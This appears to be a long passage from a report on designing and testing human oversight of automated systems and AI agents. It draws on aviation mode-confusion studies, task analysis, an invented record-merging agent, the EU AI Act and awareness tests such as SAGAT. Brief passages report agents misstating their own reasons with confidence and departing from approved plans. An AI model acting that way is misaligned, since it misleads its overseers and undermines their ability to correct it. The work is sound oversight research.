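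The box experiment is also too small to show that automation leaves perception and projection unharmed. Thirty students each completed two awareness trials, for a total of 60. If these were spread evenly over the ten levels of automation, each level had only six trials, or 18 freezes.

Students performed best in normal operation when the computer helped carry out actions and they did the planning. But when the automation failed, they recovered more slowly if they had been using batch processing or automated decision making, in which they queued up targets in advance. Kaber and Endsley think these students were concentrating on future tasks and ignoring the present state of the system. Students using automated decision making had better comprehension in trials without failures but recovered worse in trials with them, so an evaluation that tested only normal operation would have missed the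 problem.

### Displays that make the relationships visible

Process engineers have tried to support comprehension with ecological interfaces. A conventional control room display shows each measurement separately, so the operator has to combine them. An ecological interface also shows the physical relationships between them, such as the balance between the water entering a tank and the water leaving it. If the two don't match, the operator can see a leak without first suspecting one. These interfaces are intended especially for faults that designers did not anticipate, which have no alarm or procedure.

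In *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control*, Burns and colleagues (2008) had licensed operators use ecological displays, traditional displays and modern displays designed around users' needs in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. The ecological displays improved operators' awareness on two measures in scenarios that had no procedure, mainly while operators were still detecting the problem. They brought no consistent benefit when a procedure existed, and operators using them sometimes scored worse on one of the measures.

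This result is fairly narrow, but it suggests that displays of underlying relationships help most when people have to reason for themselves. Much of the benefit came during detection, so designers shouldn't assume that a display intended for comprehension will improve only comprehension.

### Projection: flight modes that change without a command

An airliner's flight management system can control its speed, heading and altitude in many modes, and the same input can have a different effect in each. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot believes the system is in one mode but it is in another. Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible case. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

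The mode can also change without a command when the aircraft reaches a target, for example when it levels off, or when the system intervenes to keep the aircraft within safe limits. On the Boeing 737-300, if a pilot selects a climb rate too high for the aircraft to maintain its speed, the system abandons that rate and switches to another mode to protect the speed. To predict what the aircraft will do next, the pilot has to know the current mode, what would end it and which mode would follow.

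Woods and Sarter conclude that automation surprises are most likely when the automation acts without having just been instructed to, the pilot's mental model has gaps, and feedback about the automation's present and future behaviour is weak. Their evidence includes three earlier studies, which Sarter and Woods reported in full.

In the first, they sent a questionnaire to 887 airline pilots who flew the 737-300, and 135 replied. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages may not hold for all 887.

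Twenty-eight incident reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded, and another 38 concerned the logic of automatic vertical navigation. In 25 of those 38, pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what the computer did.

In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet, below the planned 31,000. The crew complied but did not change the cruise altitude stored in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the crew worked out why and started the descent, the aircraft was well above its planned path. The computer then commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to it, which set off an air traffic control alert and took the aircraft to its maximum speed. The crew had entered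 a valid plan and engaged the right systems, but they failed to predict how the outdated cruise altitude would affect the descent.

In the second study, Sarter and Woods observed ten crews who were learning to fly the 737-300. The crews soon learned the standard procedures, and most early difficulties disappeared after three sessions. In later sessions, their errors and questions showed gaps in their understanding of how the parts of the system worked together. Some could describe how the automatic throttles behaved during a normal take-off but could not apply this knowledge to an aborted one.

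The third study tested prediction directly. Twenty pilots each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft, averaging about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training. The researchers built problems into the flight and asked the pilots questions during quiet periods.

Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. The unusual tasks went much worse:

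- Sixteen pilots gave an incomplete procedure for aborting a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttles will push the power back up unless the pilot disconnects them, and these pilots did not mention disconnecting them.
- Only five could name both of the main mode indications that appear during take-off. Twelve named one and three named neither.
- Five knew the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available.
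- Three knew all the ways to leave the automatic approach mode once it was following the beams to the runway, and seven knew none.

These questions partly test memory, and a pilot who can't recite a mode indication might still recognise it. The aborted take-off is stronger evidence of a problem, because a pilot who pulls the throttles back and expects them to stay there has made a wrong prediction and has very little time on the runway to discover the mistake.

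Experience helped on some tasks but not on most. Pilots may go years without finding the gaps in their knowledge, because they stick to a few familiar methods and the situations that would expose the gaps are rare. One participant told the researchers afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Self-ratings are therefore a poor test of whether a supervisor can predict an automated system.

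A later study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, found a similar pattern in pilots' ability to explain surprises after the event. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots why a properly functioning system had behaved unexpectedly, and got 178 usable questionnaires. In the easiest scenario, the aircraft turned sharply and overshot the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline, which can also happen when a pilot flies by hand. For this scenario, 83% gave only acceptable explanations.

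The share fell to 49% for a scenario in which the aircraft changed mode without a command from the pilot. The aircraft was close to its target altitude and had automatically begun to capture it when the pilot entered a lower one. The system did not respond to the new input, and the aircraft kept climbing. Only 21% could explain why an aircraft with a properly programmed descent missed its altitude restrictions, which depended on calculations that the pilot could not see.

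Flying experience did not predict who did well, although the captains averaged about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and the first officers about 2,100. Mauro and colleagues conclude that pilots need to learn four things about each mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it will do once it reaches the target or fails to. The last item most directly concerns projection, and a list of procedures can easily leave it out.

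### Showing what the automation will do

Cockpits already had mode displays when Sarter and Woods did their research, so adding a label was not enough. The label names the mode, but the pilot still has to remember what the mode does. In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, Feary and colleagues (1998) tested a display that described the aircraft's intended behaviour instead. Three groups of airline pilots flew a complete simulated flight. Pilots who received special training in the logic of vertical guidance did better than those who did not, and those who also had the new display did better still. No group had the new display without the training, so the study can't show how well the display would work alone.

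Predictor displays go further and show the future state. On a cockpit map, for example, a curved line can show where the aircraft will be if it continues its present turn. In a control room, a similar display shows where a temperature or tank level is heading, so the operator does not have to work it out from the recent trend.

Yin and colleagues (2015), in *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface*, tested how detailed such a prediction should be. Fifty people without professional experience controlled a simulated mixing process, either with no predictor or with one of four that differed in precision. More detail generally helped, and the two coarsest predictors were clearly inferior, but a display with intermediate detail produced the best overall results. Professional operators, who already know how their plant responds, might benefit less.

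A predictor that extends the current trend would not have solved the problems that Sarter and Woods found. Just before an automatic mode change, it would show the aircraft continuing to climb or descend, and a pilot who trusted it would be more surprised than one without it. To help, the display has to calculate the next mode change and show when it will happen and what the aircraft will do afterwards.

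## Listing what an overseer must notice, understand and predict

A display can warn a pilot about the next mode change only if its designer knew that pilots needed the warning. Endsley's goal-directed task analysis is one way to find out what people need. Debra Jones and Endsley give full instructions in a chapter of Hoffman's *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005).

### From goals to facts

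The analysis produces a tree of goals, decisions and facts. The person's overall goal is at the top and usually divides into three to six main goals, which divide into sub-goals. An army operations officer's overall goal, for instance, is to plan and execute the mission. One main goal is to do so with the fewest casualties, and one of its sub-goals is to work out how the plan has to change.

Each sub-goal has a list of decisions under it, written as questions. For example, an intelligence officer who has to determine how the environment affects friendly forces must answer "what is the impact of weather on friendly forces?" Each question has a list of the facts that help to answer it, sorted into perception, comprehension and projection.

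A list based on goals rather than tasks stays valid when the equipment changes. Pilots navigate differently in an automated cockpit than in an older one, but in both they need to know where they are and how far they have strayed from their course. The analyst also lists facts that no current system can supply. This matters for AI oversight because a designer who lists only what an agent's log already contains will not discover what the log lacks.

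Questions with a yes-or-no answer usually don't count as decisions, and neither do questions about a single fact. One of the chapter's examples, "Can I safely deploy my assets?", breaks this rule. The rule is useful even for an overseer who must eventually click yes or no, because asking "What will this do to our customers' records?" instead of "Should I approve this?" indicates which facts matter.

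Experts tend to name raw data, such as altitude. The analyst then asks what they use it for, and they might answer that they need to know how far the aircraft is from its assigned altitude, which is comprehension. When an expert names something broad, such as the enemy's strength, the analyst asks what goes into it. Some facts fit two levels. The distance between two aircraft is comprehension if it means their distance now, and projection if it means their distance further along their paths. In their chapter in Hoffman, Jones and Endsley advise analysts not to worry much about such cases, since the levels are mainly an aid to thinking.

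The whole procedure has eight steps:

1. Read job descriptions, manuals and performance standards, without deciding in advance what the goals are.
2. Interview experienced people one at a time, for at most two hours each.
3. Draft the tree of goals.
4. Add decisions and facts from the interview notes, and use manuals to fill gaps.
5. Show part of the draft to more experts and ask what else they would need to know.
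6. Revise the tree and combine similar goals.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until the tree is complete.
8. Ask a larger group to check it, and watch people do the job or a simulation of it. If someone looks for a fact that the tree lacks, find out why.

Interviews typically take three to ten sessions. In *Goal Directed Task Analysis*, an online discussion among practitioners, Dulude (2024) asked how to turn interviews into a tree. Endsley replied that her team drafts a tree after the first interview and uses it to see where information is missing. Different experts focus on different goals, so each interview tends to fill in a different part of the tree.

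The method depends on the analyst's judgement and on having experts to interview. Experts on overseeing AI agents are hard to find, because few people have done it for long. Those overseers' habits may reflect what today's tools happen to show, so the analyst has to question them more closely about what they would ideally know.

### Two people watching one rover

What belongs on the list depends on the person, as Sanneman and Shah's example of a planetary rover shows. The rover classifies rocks because water is more likely near certain types, and it chooses its own route and scientific tasks. An engineer is responsible for the rover's health and a scientist for its scientific work, and both can request new actions.

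| Level | Engineer | Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Terrain, battery level, planned path, next stop, next scientific task | Next scientific task, image of the rock, the rock's classification |
| Comprehension | Cost of each path, areas the rover can't cross, battery use of the path and of each task, value the rover assigns to each task | Value the rover assigns to each task, features behind the classification, its sensitivity to light |
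| Projection | How far the rover can still travel, charge left after each possible task | How the rover would classify the rock in different light |

The two lists share only the next task and the values of the possible tasks. Sanneman and Shah keep the other items separate because unnecessary information could overload either person.

The example omits the engineer's decisions, however, so it is hard to tell whether every entry belongs. An engineer who chooses which task to drop when power runs short needs to know how much the rover values each task, but one who only decides whether the rover can move safely probably doesn't.

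### An invented example: an agent that merges customer records

In an invented example, a company has 200,000 customer records, and many customers appear twice. An AI agent must find and merge the duplicates. It processes 500 records a minute, so the run takes almost seven hours. An engineer approves the agent's plan before it starts, can pause the agent while it works, and can undo its changes afterwards.

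The agent's task is to merge duplicates. The engineer's overall goal is to keep the records accurate and usable. This goal has three sub-goals, each leading to one decision: let through only changes that improve the records, stop any damage early, and fix whatever went wrong.

| Decision | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Struck out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve:** what will this plan do to the records and to the systems that use them? | Which fields the agent will change; whether it will work on the live database; whether there is a working backup | The rule for treating two records as one person, and whether it fits the company's idea of a customer | Which customers the rule would merge wrongly; what the billing system will do with merged records | The order of the batches; the plans the agent rejected |
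| **Pause:** how does the run differ from the plan, and what will happen if it continues? | The current step; how many records the agent has changed and deleted | Whether a departure from the plan endangers records or is a harmless retry | What the agent will change next; what state the records will be in if it stops halfway through a batch | The percentage completed; the agent's full reasoning |
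| **Undo:** which changes should the engineer reverse, and at what cost? | The old and new values of every changed record; edits by staff since the run | Whether wrong merges came from the rule or from a few faulty records | Which later edits a reversal would erase | How long the run took; the agent's next job |

The last column comes from asking whether the engineer would act differently if a given fact were different. An engineer who sees records disappearing should pause the agent whether the job is 40% or 60% complete, so the percentage can be left out. Whether a backup exists must be included, because the engineer should refuse the plan without one.

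The rule for matching records passes the test for two reasons. Suppose the agent merges any two records with the same surname, address and phone number. An engineer who knows this can predict that the agent will merge the records of a mother and daughter who share all three, and can reject the plan. If the engineer misses the problem, knowing the rule still helps in undoing the damage, because a bad rule makes every merge suspect, whereas a few wrong phone numbers would affect only the customers listed with them.

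The agent might also report that it is 97% sure of a merge. This figure belongs in the table only if someone has checked that the agent tends to report lower figures for wrong merges than for correct ones. Otherwise, the engineer has no good reason to treat 97% differently from 90%.

The test can remove too much, because two facts may each change nothing alone but reveal a problem together, and nobody can imagine every failure in advance. A sensible compromise is to take the removed facts off the main screen but keep them in the log.

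### Before, during and after the agent acts

The table also shows that what the engineer needs depends on when oversight happens. At approval, any mistakes are still in the future, so the decision relies on projection. The engineer needs to know the matching rule mostly to predict which customers it would get wrong.

During the run, the decision to pause depends mainly on perception (what the agent is doing) and projection (what it will do next). If the engineer spends three minutes reading the reasons for the agent's actions before pausing it, the agent works through another 1,500 records. It is usually better to pause first and ask why afterwards, if pausing is safe. The engineer should find out before the run whether stopping halfway through a batch would leave broken records.

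Afterwards, the decision depends mostly on perception and comprehension. The engineer has to establish what the agent changed and why some of the changes were wrong. Projection still matters because reversing the changes could erase a new address that a customer gave the company an hour ago.

### How 17 developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work. Twelve used them daily, and 12 worked at the researchers' employer, Microsoft. The researchers found four forms of oversight, which they call a priori control, co-planning, real-time monitoring and post hoc review. They asked what developers did before, during and after a run, so the interviews show what people look at in each period but can't confirm that oversight naturally divides this way.

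**A priori control** means setting limits before giving the agent a task. Some developers wrote standing instructions or kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while others used the default settings. Many felt they had little real control and often lacked information about how the agent reasoned or where their data went.

**Co-planning** means working out the task with the agent. Developers revised its plans, split the work into small pieces and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. They found it hard to judge how much detail the agent needed and to put their intentions into words.

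Both forms confirm that projection matters before a run, but the developers mostly handled this by making the agent easier to predict. A small task with a defined input and output leaves the agent few choices. If the software enforces a block on deletions, nobody has to predict whether the agent will delete something.

**Real-time monitoring** was rare, and most developers never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked. They noticed trouble from rough signs, such as an unusually long run. One said the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, but always confident. Correcting an agent mid-run was also unreliable, so another developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

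We therefore learn little from these interviews about what people need during a run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers could skip monitoring because they gave agents small, quick tasks. Working for seven hours on live records is a different kind of task. The interviews also date from July and August 2025.

**Post hoc review** was the form developers discussed most. They read the changed files, ran tests and sometimes had another AI model check the work. They had a lot of code to review, and it was slow to understand because they had not written it. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" on a change as small as a font size. After each correction, they felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed something else.

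Perception and comprehension dominated here, but comprehension mostly meant understanding how the code worked. Some developers cared much less about why the agent had written it that way. Projection mattered more than the invented example suggests. One developer approved every line individually because colleagues would rely on that developer's knowledge of the code when they connected other software to it.

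Code review happens after the agent has finished but often before anyone uses the code, so the reviewer is both checking the agent's work and approving its consequences. A designer should therefore ask whether the consequences have already happened, not only whether the agent has stopped.

Developers also used four shortcuts in their reviews:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. This replaces perception with an old prediction, and it fails whenever the agent departs from the plan.
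- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. As several developers pointed out, this is only as good as the tests.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's summaries and its stated reasons for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed.

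Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to check. That is plausible, but they did not measure how many errors overseers miss when they use them. At least the first shortcut is fairly easy to remedy, because software can compare the agent's actions with the approved plan and show the overseer only the differences.

### Other people who oversee the same system

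People other than the engineer also have a claim to information about the agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers and illustrates them with a hospital. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report about one patient. In the systemic layer, a designer looks for declining accuracy across many cases and may retrain the system. In the compliance layer, a compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts, for example by ordering retraining after reading patients' reports.

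In the invented example, the engineer belongs to the real-time layer. The agent's developers decide whether to change it, so they need to know how often engineers undo its merges, for which kinds of customer, and since which version. Compliance staff decide whether the company is meeting its obligations, so they need to know who approved each run, what that person saw, and whether the company can still recover deleted records.

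Each role therefore needs its own list. The length of a run would not change the engineer's decision to undo a merge, but a developer might notice from it that runs have slowed since the last update. One person can hold two roles. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who overrides a result and also reports a pattern of similar errors to the people who can fix the system.

Gaube and colleagues name three conditions for successful monitoring: the information is available, the overseer detects it, and the overseer interprets it correctly. The first two correspond to perception and the third mostly to comprehension. None corresponds to projection, which comes in when overseers assess the risk. For that assessment, Gaube and colleagues suggest tools that simulate the consequences of an error.

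They add two conditions for intervention, that the overseer is able to act and that the action is feasible. A list of facts can't guarantee either. For example, an engineer may know exactly which merges were wrong but lack permission to reverse them.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other. This suggests the template can uncover gaps in a design, but nobody has yet shown that using it reduces harm.

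### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these needs legal requirements. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It also lists what the assigned overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The left column paraphrases that list from the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The levels are an interpretation, since the Act does not use them.

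| The overseer must be able to | Level | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations | A mental model, which supports projection | Knowing that the agent confuses relatives who live together |
| Monitor it and detect anomalies | Perception, with enough comprehension to recognise an anomaly | Noticing that the agent is deleting more records than it merges |
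| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | None, as this concerns the overseer's own behaviour | Realising that one has approved 40 plans without reading them |
| Interpret its output correctly | Comprehension | Knowing that "merged" means the second record is gone |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Potentially all three, as the basis for a decision | Refusing the plan or undoing the merges |
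| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Perception and projection | Knowing when to pause and what a pause would leave behind |

The list does not explicitly require the overseer to predict the system's next action or to know why it produced a particular output. Interpreting an output correctly is closer to Endsley's comprehension, which concerns what a fact means, than to Sanneman and Shah's, which concerns why the system acted. A designer who used Article 14 as a complete list of needs could therefore neglect the facts that matter most when someone approves an agent's plan.

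These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists by area, such as education and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that fall under EU product legislation. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

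Article 14 probably would not apply to the agent in the invented example. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Merging customer records does not obviously fall into a high-risk category.

They also argue that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to run largely on their own. In the seven-hour merge, for example, an engineer who approves the plan and turns to other work can still stop the agent, but won't know when to stop it unless the software sends an alert.

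## Testing whether an overseer has reached each level

The table of facts for the database agent, which merges a company's duplicate customer records under an engineer's supervision, can become a test with little extra work, because each entry can be turned into a question with a checkable answer. Engineers can answer these questions before anyone has designed an explanation.

Testing the engineers before building an explanation shows which facts they already get from the existing screens and don't need explained. It also gives any later explanation a score to beat. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) advises testers of military equipment to make a similar comparison, between a system meant to improve awareness and the one it replaces. A designer who writes the questions after building the explanation will also be tempted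 to ask about whatever it contains.

### From a list of facts to questions

For each fact, the designer writes a question, decides where the true answer will come from, and sets how close the overseer's answer has to be. If the engineer would act the same way after 900 deletions as after 1,000, an answer within 10% is good enough. If nobody can find a source for the true answer, the designer learns early that an explanation couldn't reliably supply it either.

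| Level | Before the run | During the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Will the agent work on the live database or on a copy? | Roughly how many records has the agent deleted so far? | Which of these five records did the agent change? |
| Comprehension | Which of these four rules does the agent use to decide that two records belong to one person? | The agent has just repeated a batch. Is this a harmless retry, or does it endanger records? | These three merges were wrong. Did the matching rule cause them, or did faulty phone numbers? |
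| Projection | Here are ten pairs of records. Which pairs will the agent merge? | If you paused the agent now, what state would the current batch be in? | If you reversed this merge, which later edits by staff would disappear? |

The ten pairs should be new to the engineer, who could otherwise answer by remembering the examples in the plan. They should also include difficult cases, such as the mother and daughter whose details match.

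Questions like these work for only one role and one system, while a general question, such as whether the engineer felt well informed, can be used anywhere and takes almost no effort to prepare. Green and colleagues consider tailored measures generally better and think the extra work is justified when a system is supposed to affect awareness, as any explanation is.

### Freezing the simulation: SAGAT

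The best-known way to ask such questions is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Endsley, who invented it, gives instructions in a chapter of Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). She developed it mainly with fighter pilots in simulators, but the steps suit an AI agent too:

1. Build a representative simulation. For the database agent, this could be a run on a copy of the records, with the engineer's usual screens and the other work that competes for attention.
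2. Let participants practise. Three to five freezes are usually enough.
3. Tell them to do the job as they normally would and to treat the questions as secondary.
4. Freeze the simulation at random times, but not in the first three to five minutes, and never twice within a minute.
5. Blank all the displays.
6. Ask a random selection of questions from all three levels. Participants who are unsure should guess.
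7. Restart after a fixed time, even if some questions remain. Stops of two minutes have caused no difficulty.
8. Compare the answers with the true state at the moment of the freeze. Count unanswered questions as wrong.

Past studies have needed 30 to 60 answers to each question for each design they compared.

Selecting questions at random stops participants from preparing for them. If every freeze includes a question about deletions, participants will watch deletions and neglect something else, so an apparent improvement in awareness may only be a shift in attention. Predictable freezes cause a similar problem. Researchers don't always follow this advice. *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, for example, stopped a flight simulator at six fixed points, asked 38 questions and added the correct answers into one score. A single score also doesn't show which level failed.

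A computer can count the records an agent has deleted, but it often can't supply the answer to a comprehension question. Endsley suggests that an expert with access to all the information should decide what a perfectly informed person would have answered. Some projection questions are easier, because the researcher can let the simulation run on and see what happens.

Marking answers right or wrong can reward a person for being suspicious. An engineer who thinks every action by the agent looks wrong will catch all the real errors, but will also often stop the agent when nothing is wrong. Collier and Follesø, in a later chapter of Garland and Endsley's volume, describe a version of SAGAT for nuclear control rooms that accounts for both kinds of mistake. Operators say whether quantities such as the water level in the pressurizer have risen, fallen or stayed the same compared with the recent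 past, how they compare with normal, and how they will change in the next few minutes. The scoring counts both the changes that operators miss and the changes they report that never happened.

### Objections to freezing

One objection is that SAGAT tests memory. A controller doesn't need to remember an aircraft's call sign if they can glance at the screen to find it. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) point out in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* that controllers can be surprisingly poor at SAGAT questions about information they could normally see.

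Endsley replies that people could still answer after five or six minutes of a freeze, with no sign that their knowledge had faded. Her later meta-analysis also found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. Both findings suggest that people who answer wrongly usually haven't forgotten the fact during the freeze. But they don't fully address the objection from Durso and colleagues that a competent person may never have stored the fact. A wrong answer in SAGAT shows that the person didn't have the fact in mind, but they may still have been able to find it.

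The other objection is that freezes disturb the work. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, who each flew 15 simulated missions. In a third of the 90 missions, the pilots knew there would be no freeze. In another third they expected one that never came, and in the rest they expected one and got it. They shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions. They were shot down themselves slightly more often when they expected a freeze that didn't come, but the difference was not statistically significant.

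Six pilots are too few to rule out a small effect. Air combat also keeps people busy, whereas an engineer watching a seven-hour merge is likely to lose focus, and a surprise quiz every half hour might keep that engineer unusually alert. Endsley suggests running half of the trials without freezes as a precaution, which seems well worth doing for slow, boring oversight.

### Asking while the display stays visible

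Durso and colleagues use the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the researcher asks a person questions while they keep working with their screens on. The researcher mainly measures how quickly the person answers, because someone with good awareness should either know the answer or know where to look.

Twelve experienced air traffic control instructors took part in a trial of the method. The experimenter phoned each instructor, asked something like "Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?", and timed the reply. Half the questions were about the present and half were about the future. The instructors also completed a SAGAT session, a session with self-ratings, and two sessions with planted errors.

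Controllers who were better at questions about the future had fewer control actions left to do at the end of a session, which is a sign of efficient work, while those who were better at questions about the present had more left. Durso and colleagues suggest that a controller can concentrate on the present at the expense of the future. The result is tentative because there were only 12 participants, but it is a good reason to report the levels separately.

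*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 systematic reviews of the available methods, including Endsley's meta-analysis of SAGAT and SPAM. In the table, "sensitivity" is the share of studies in which the method detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had reason to expect.

| Method | Display | What the researcher records | Sensitivity | Studies in which it harmed the work or added workload |
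|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | Hidden | Correct answers | 85.5% of 152 studies; 94% of the 64 that followed the instructions | 0 of 11 |
| SPAM | Visible | Speed and correct answers | 64% | 6 of 15 |

SPAM scores also tend to vary with workload, partly because a busy person can postpone the question. Moens and colleagues conclude that SAGAT is current best practice, although some of the reviews they cover found it intrusive, and the evidence on its reliability is limited and mixed.

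The gap between 94% and 64% probably overstates the real difference. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, point out that Endsley gave a study credit if at least one of its results was significant, which favours studies with many results. In their example, with 24 participants and a medium-sized true effect, a single test is significant 41% of the time, but at least one of three is significant 79% of the time. The 94% figure comes from SAGAT studies that analysed their results by level or by question, which gave them more chances to find a significant result. The figure of 0 in 11 has a different weakness, since a small study can easily miss a real disturbance.

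Bakdash and colleagues mainly criticise Endsley's estimate of how well awareness predicts performance. Endsley averaged only the significant and nearly significant correlations, which gives 0.46. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the same papers, the average fell to 0.29. A correlation of 0.29 means that differences in awareness account for about 8% of the differences in performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate link.

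For AI oversight, whether a test hides the displays can depend on the decision the overseer has to make. An engineer who has seconds to pause an agent must already have the facts in mind, so the test should hide the displays. An engineer who reviews the run the next morning can look things up, so a better test leaves the log open and sets a time limit.

### Self-ratings

The easiest test to run is to ask people how much they understand. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate the demands on their attention, how much attention they had available, and how well they understood the situation.

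Most of the studies that Moens and colleagues cover found no significant correlation between these ratings and scores on SAGAT or SPAM. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload instead. They also depend on the outcome, so a person who succeeded by luck may report excellent awareness. This is consistent with Sarter and Woods's study, in which pilots had flown for years without discovering the gaps in their knowledge.

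Green and colleagues accept established self-ratings when a system only needs to avoid reducing awareness, but they call for objective tests when the system is meant to improve it. Confidence ratings are still useful alongside objective questions, because an engineer who is wrong but unsure will probably check before approving a plan, while one who is wrong and certain probably won't. An explanation that raises confidence without raising accuracy therefore makes oversight worse.

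### Planted errors, true causes and predictions

Researchers in explainable AI have their own tests, and these fit the three levels fairly well.

To test **perception**, the researcher makes the AI system do something wrong and sees whether the overseer notices. SAGAT can't test whether people notice a problem without a hint, because a question about deletions makes them think about deletions, and nobody gives them that hint in real work. In the sessions with planted errors, Durso and colleagues had pilots read back instructions wrongly or disobey them, and timed how long the controller took to correct each error. They kept the errors at least a minute apart and away from the start and end of the session.

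A test of the database agent should include some runs with no error, so that the researcher can count false alarms. The researcher should also ask engineers who let a wrong deletion pass whether they saw it. Those who saw it but thought it was planned did not fail at perception.

In a comprehension test, the overseer sees something the system did and picks the cause from several plausible options. The researcher has to know the right answer, and the surest way to know it is to create the cause. For example, the agent could have a faulty matching rule in some runs, and a sound rule but wrong phone numbers in others. The wrong options should call for different actions from the right one, since confusing two causes with the same remedy does no harm. With four options, an overseer who guesses will be right 25% of the time on average.

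If the answer key is the AI system's own account of its reasons, and that account is false, the engineers who believe it get the highest scores.

Simulation tasks test projection, the ability to predict what the system will do. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output for a changed input. The accuracy of these predictions is called simulatability. A prediction is correct if it matches what the system does, even when the system is wrong. For example, if the agent would wrongly merge the mother and daughter, the correct prediction is that it will merge them.

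### Calculating the gain from an explanation

High accuracy alone doesn't show that an explanation helped, because some systems are easy to predict without one. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, therefore test in two phases. In phase 1, the predictor sees the original input, the system's answer and the changed input. In phase 2, the predictor also sees the system's explanation of its original answer. The simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy:

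**gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it**

Suppose engineers see a pair of records and what the agent did with them, then predict what the agent would do if one detail, such as a phone number, were different. One group makes 200 predictions without explanations and gets 124 right (62%). Another group makes 200 with explanations and gets 142 right (71%), which is 9 percentage points higher.

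The standard error of that difference is √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.71 × 0.29/200), or about 4.7 points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that in each direction, from just below zero to about 18 points, so the explanation may have helped a lot or not at all. With 400 predictions in each group and the same accuracy, the interval would run from 2.5 to 15.5 points. Both calculations treat every prediction as independent. If 20 engineers make ten predictions each, the real uncertainty is probably larger, because one engineer's predictions tend to resemble each other.

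The researcher also has to check what a person could score by always guessing that the answer won't change. Suppose the agent's decision stayed the same in 140 of the 200 cases. That guess would then be right 70% of the time, which beats the engineers without explanations and nearly matches those with them. Splitting the results shows why this matters:

| | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
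|---|---|---|
| Decision stayed the same (140 cases) | 104 (74%) | 126 (90%) |
| Decision changed (60 cases) | 20 (33%) | 16 (27%) |
| All 200 cases | 124 (62%) | 142 (71%) |

In this invented result, the explanations made engineers more likely to expect no change. Their total score rose, but they got slightly worse at predicting when the agent would behave differently, which is what an overseer most needs to predict. A fairer test would use equal numbers of changed and unchanged decisions, with a separate score for each.

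### How a good score can mislead

An explanation can raise the score by giving away the answer. If the task is to predict whether the agent merged two records, and the explanation begins "I merged these because", the engineer only has to read the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) offers a correction. The researchers check whether a predictor can work out the answer from the explanation alone, calculate the gain in score separately for explanations that leak the answer and those that don't, and average the two gains.

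Asking about a changed input reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Hong and Roth give an example in which the new question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, although the text mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. Without an explanation, the predictor expected the AI model to give a date. After seeing the model's reasoning, which included the fact that the text doesn't mention the Eastern office, the predictor correctly expected the model not to answer. The formula counts this as a success, but the predictor learned a fact about the text and perhaps nothing about the model.

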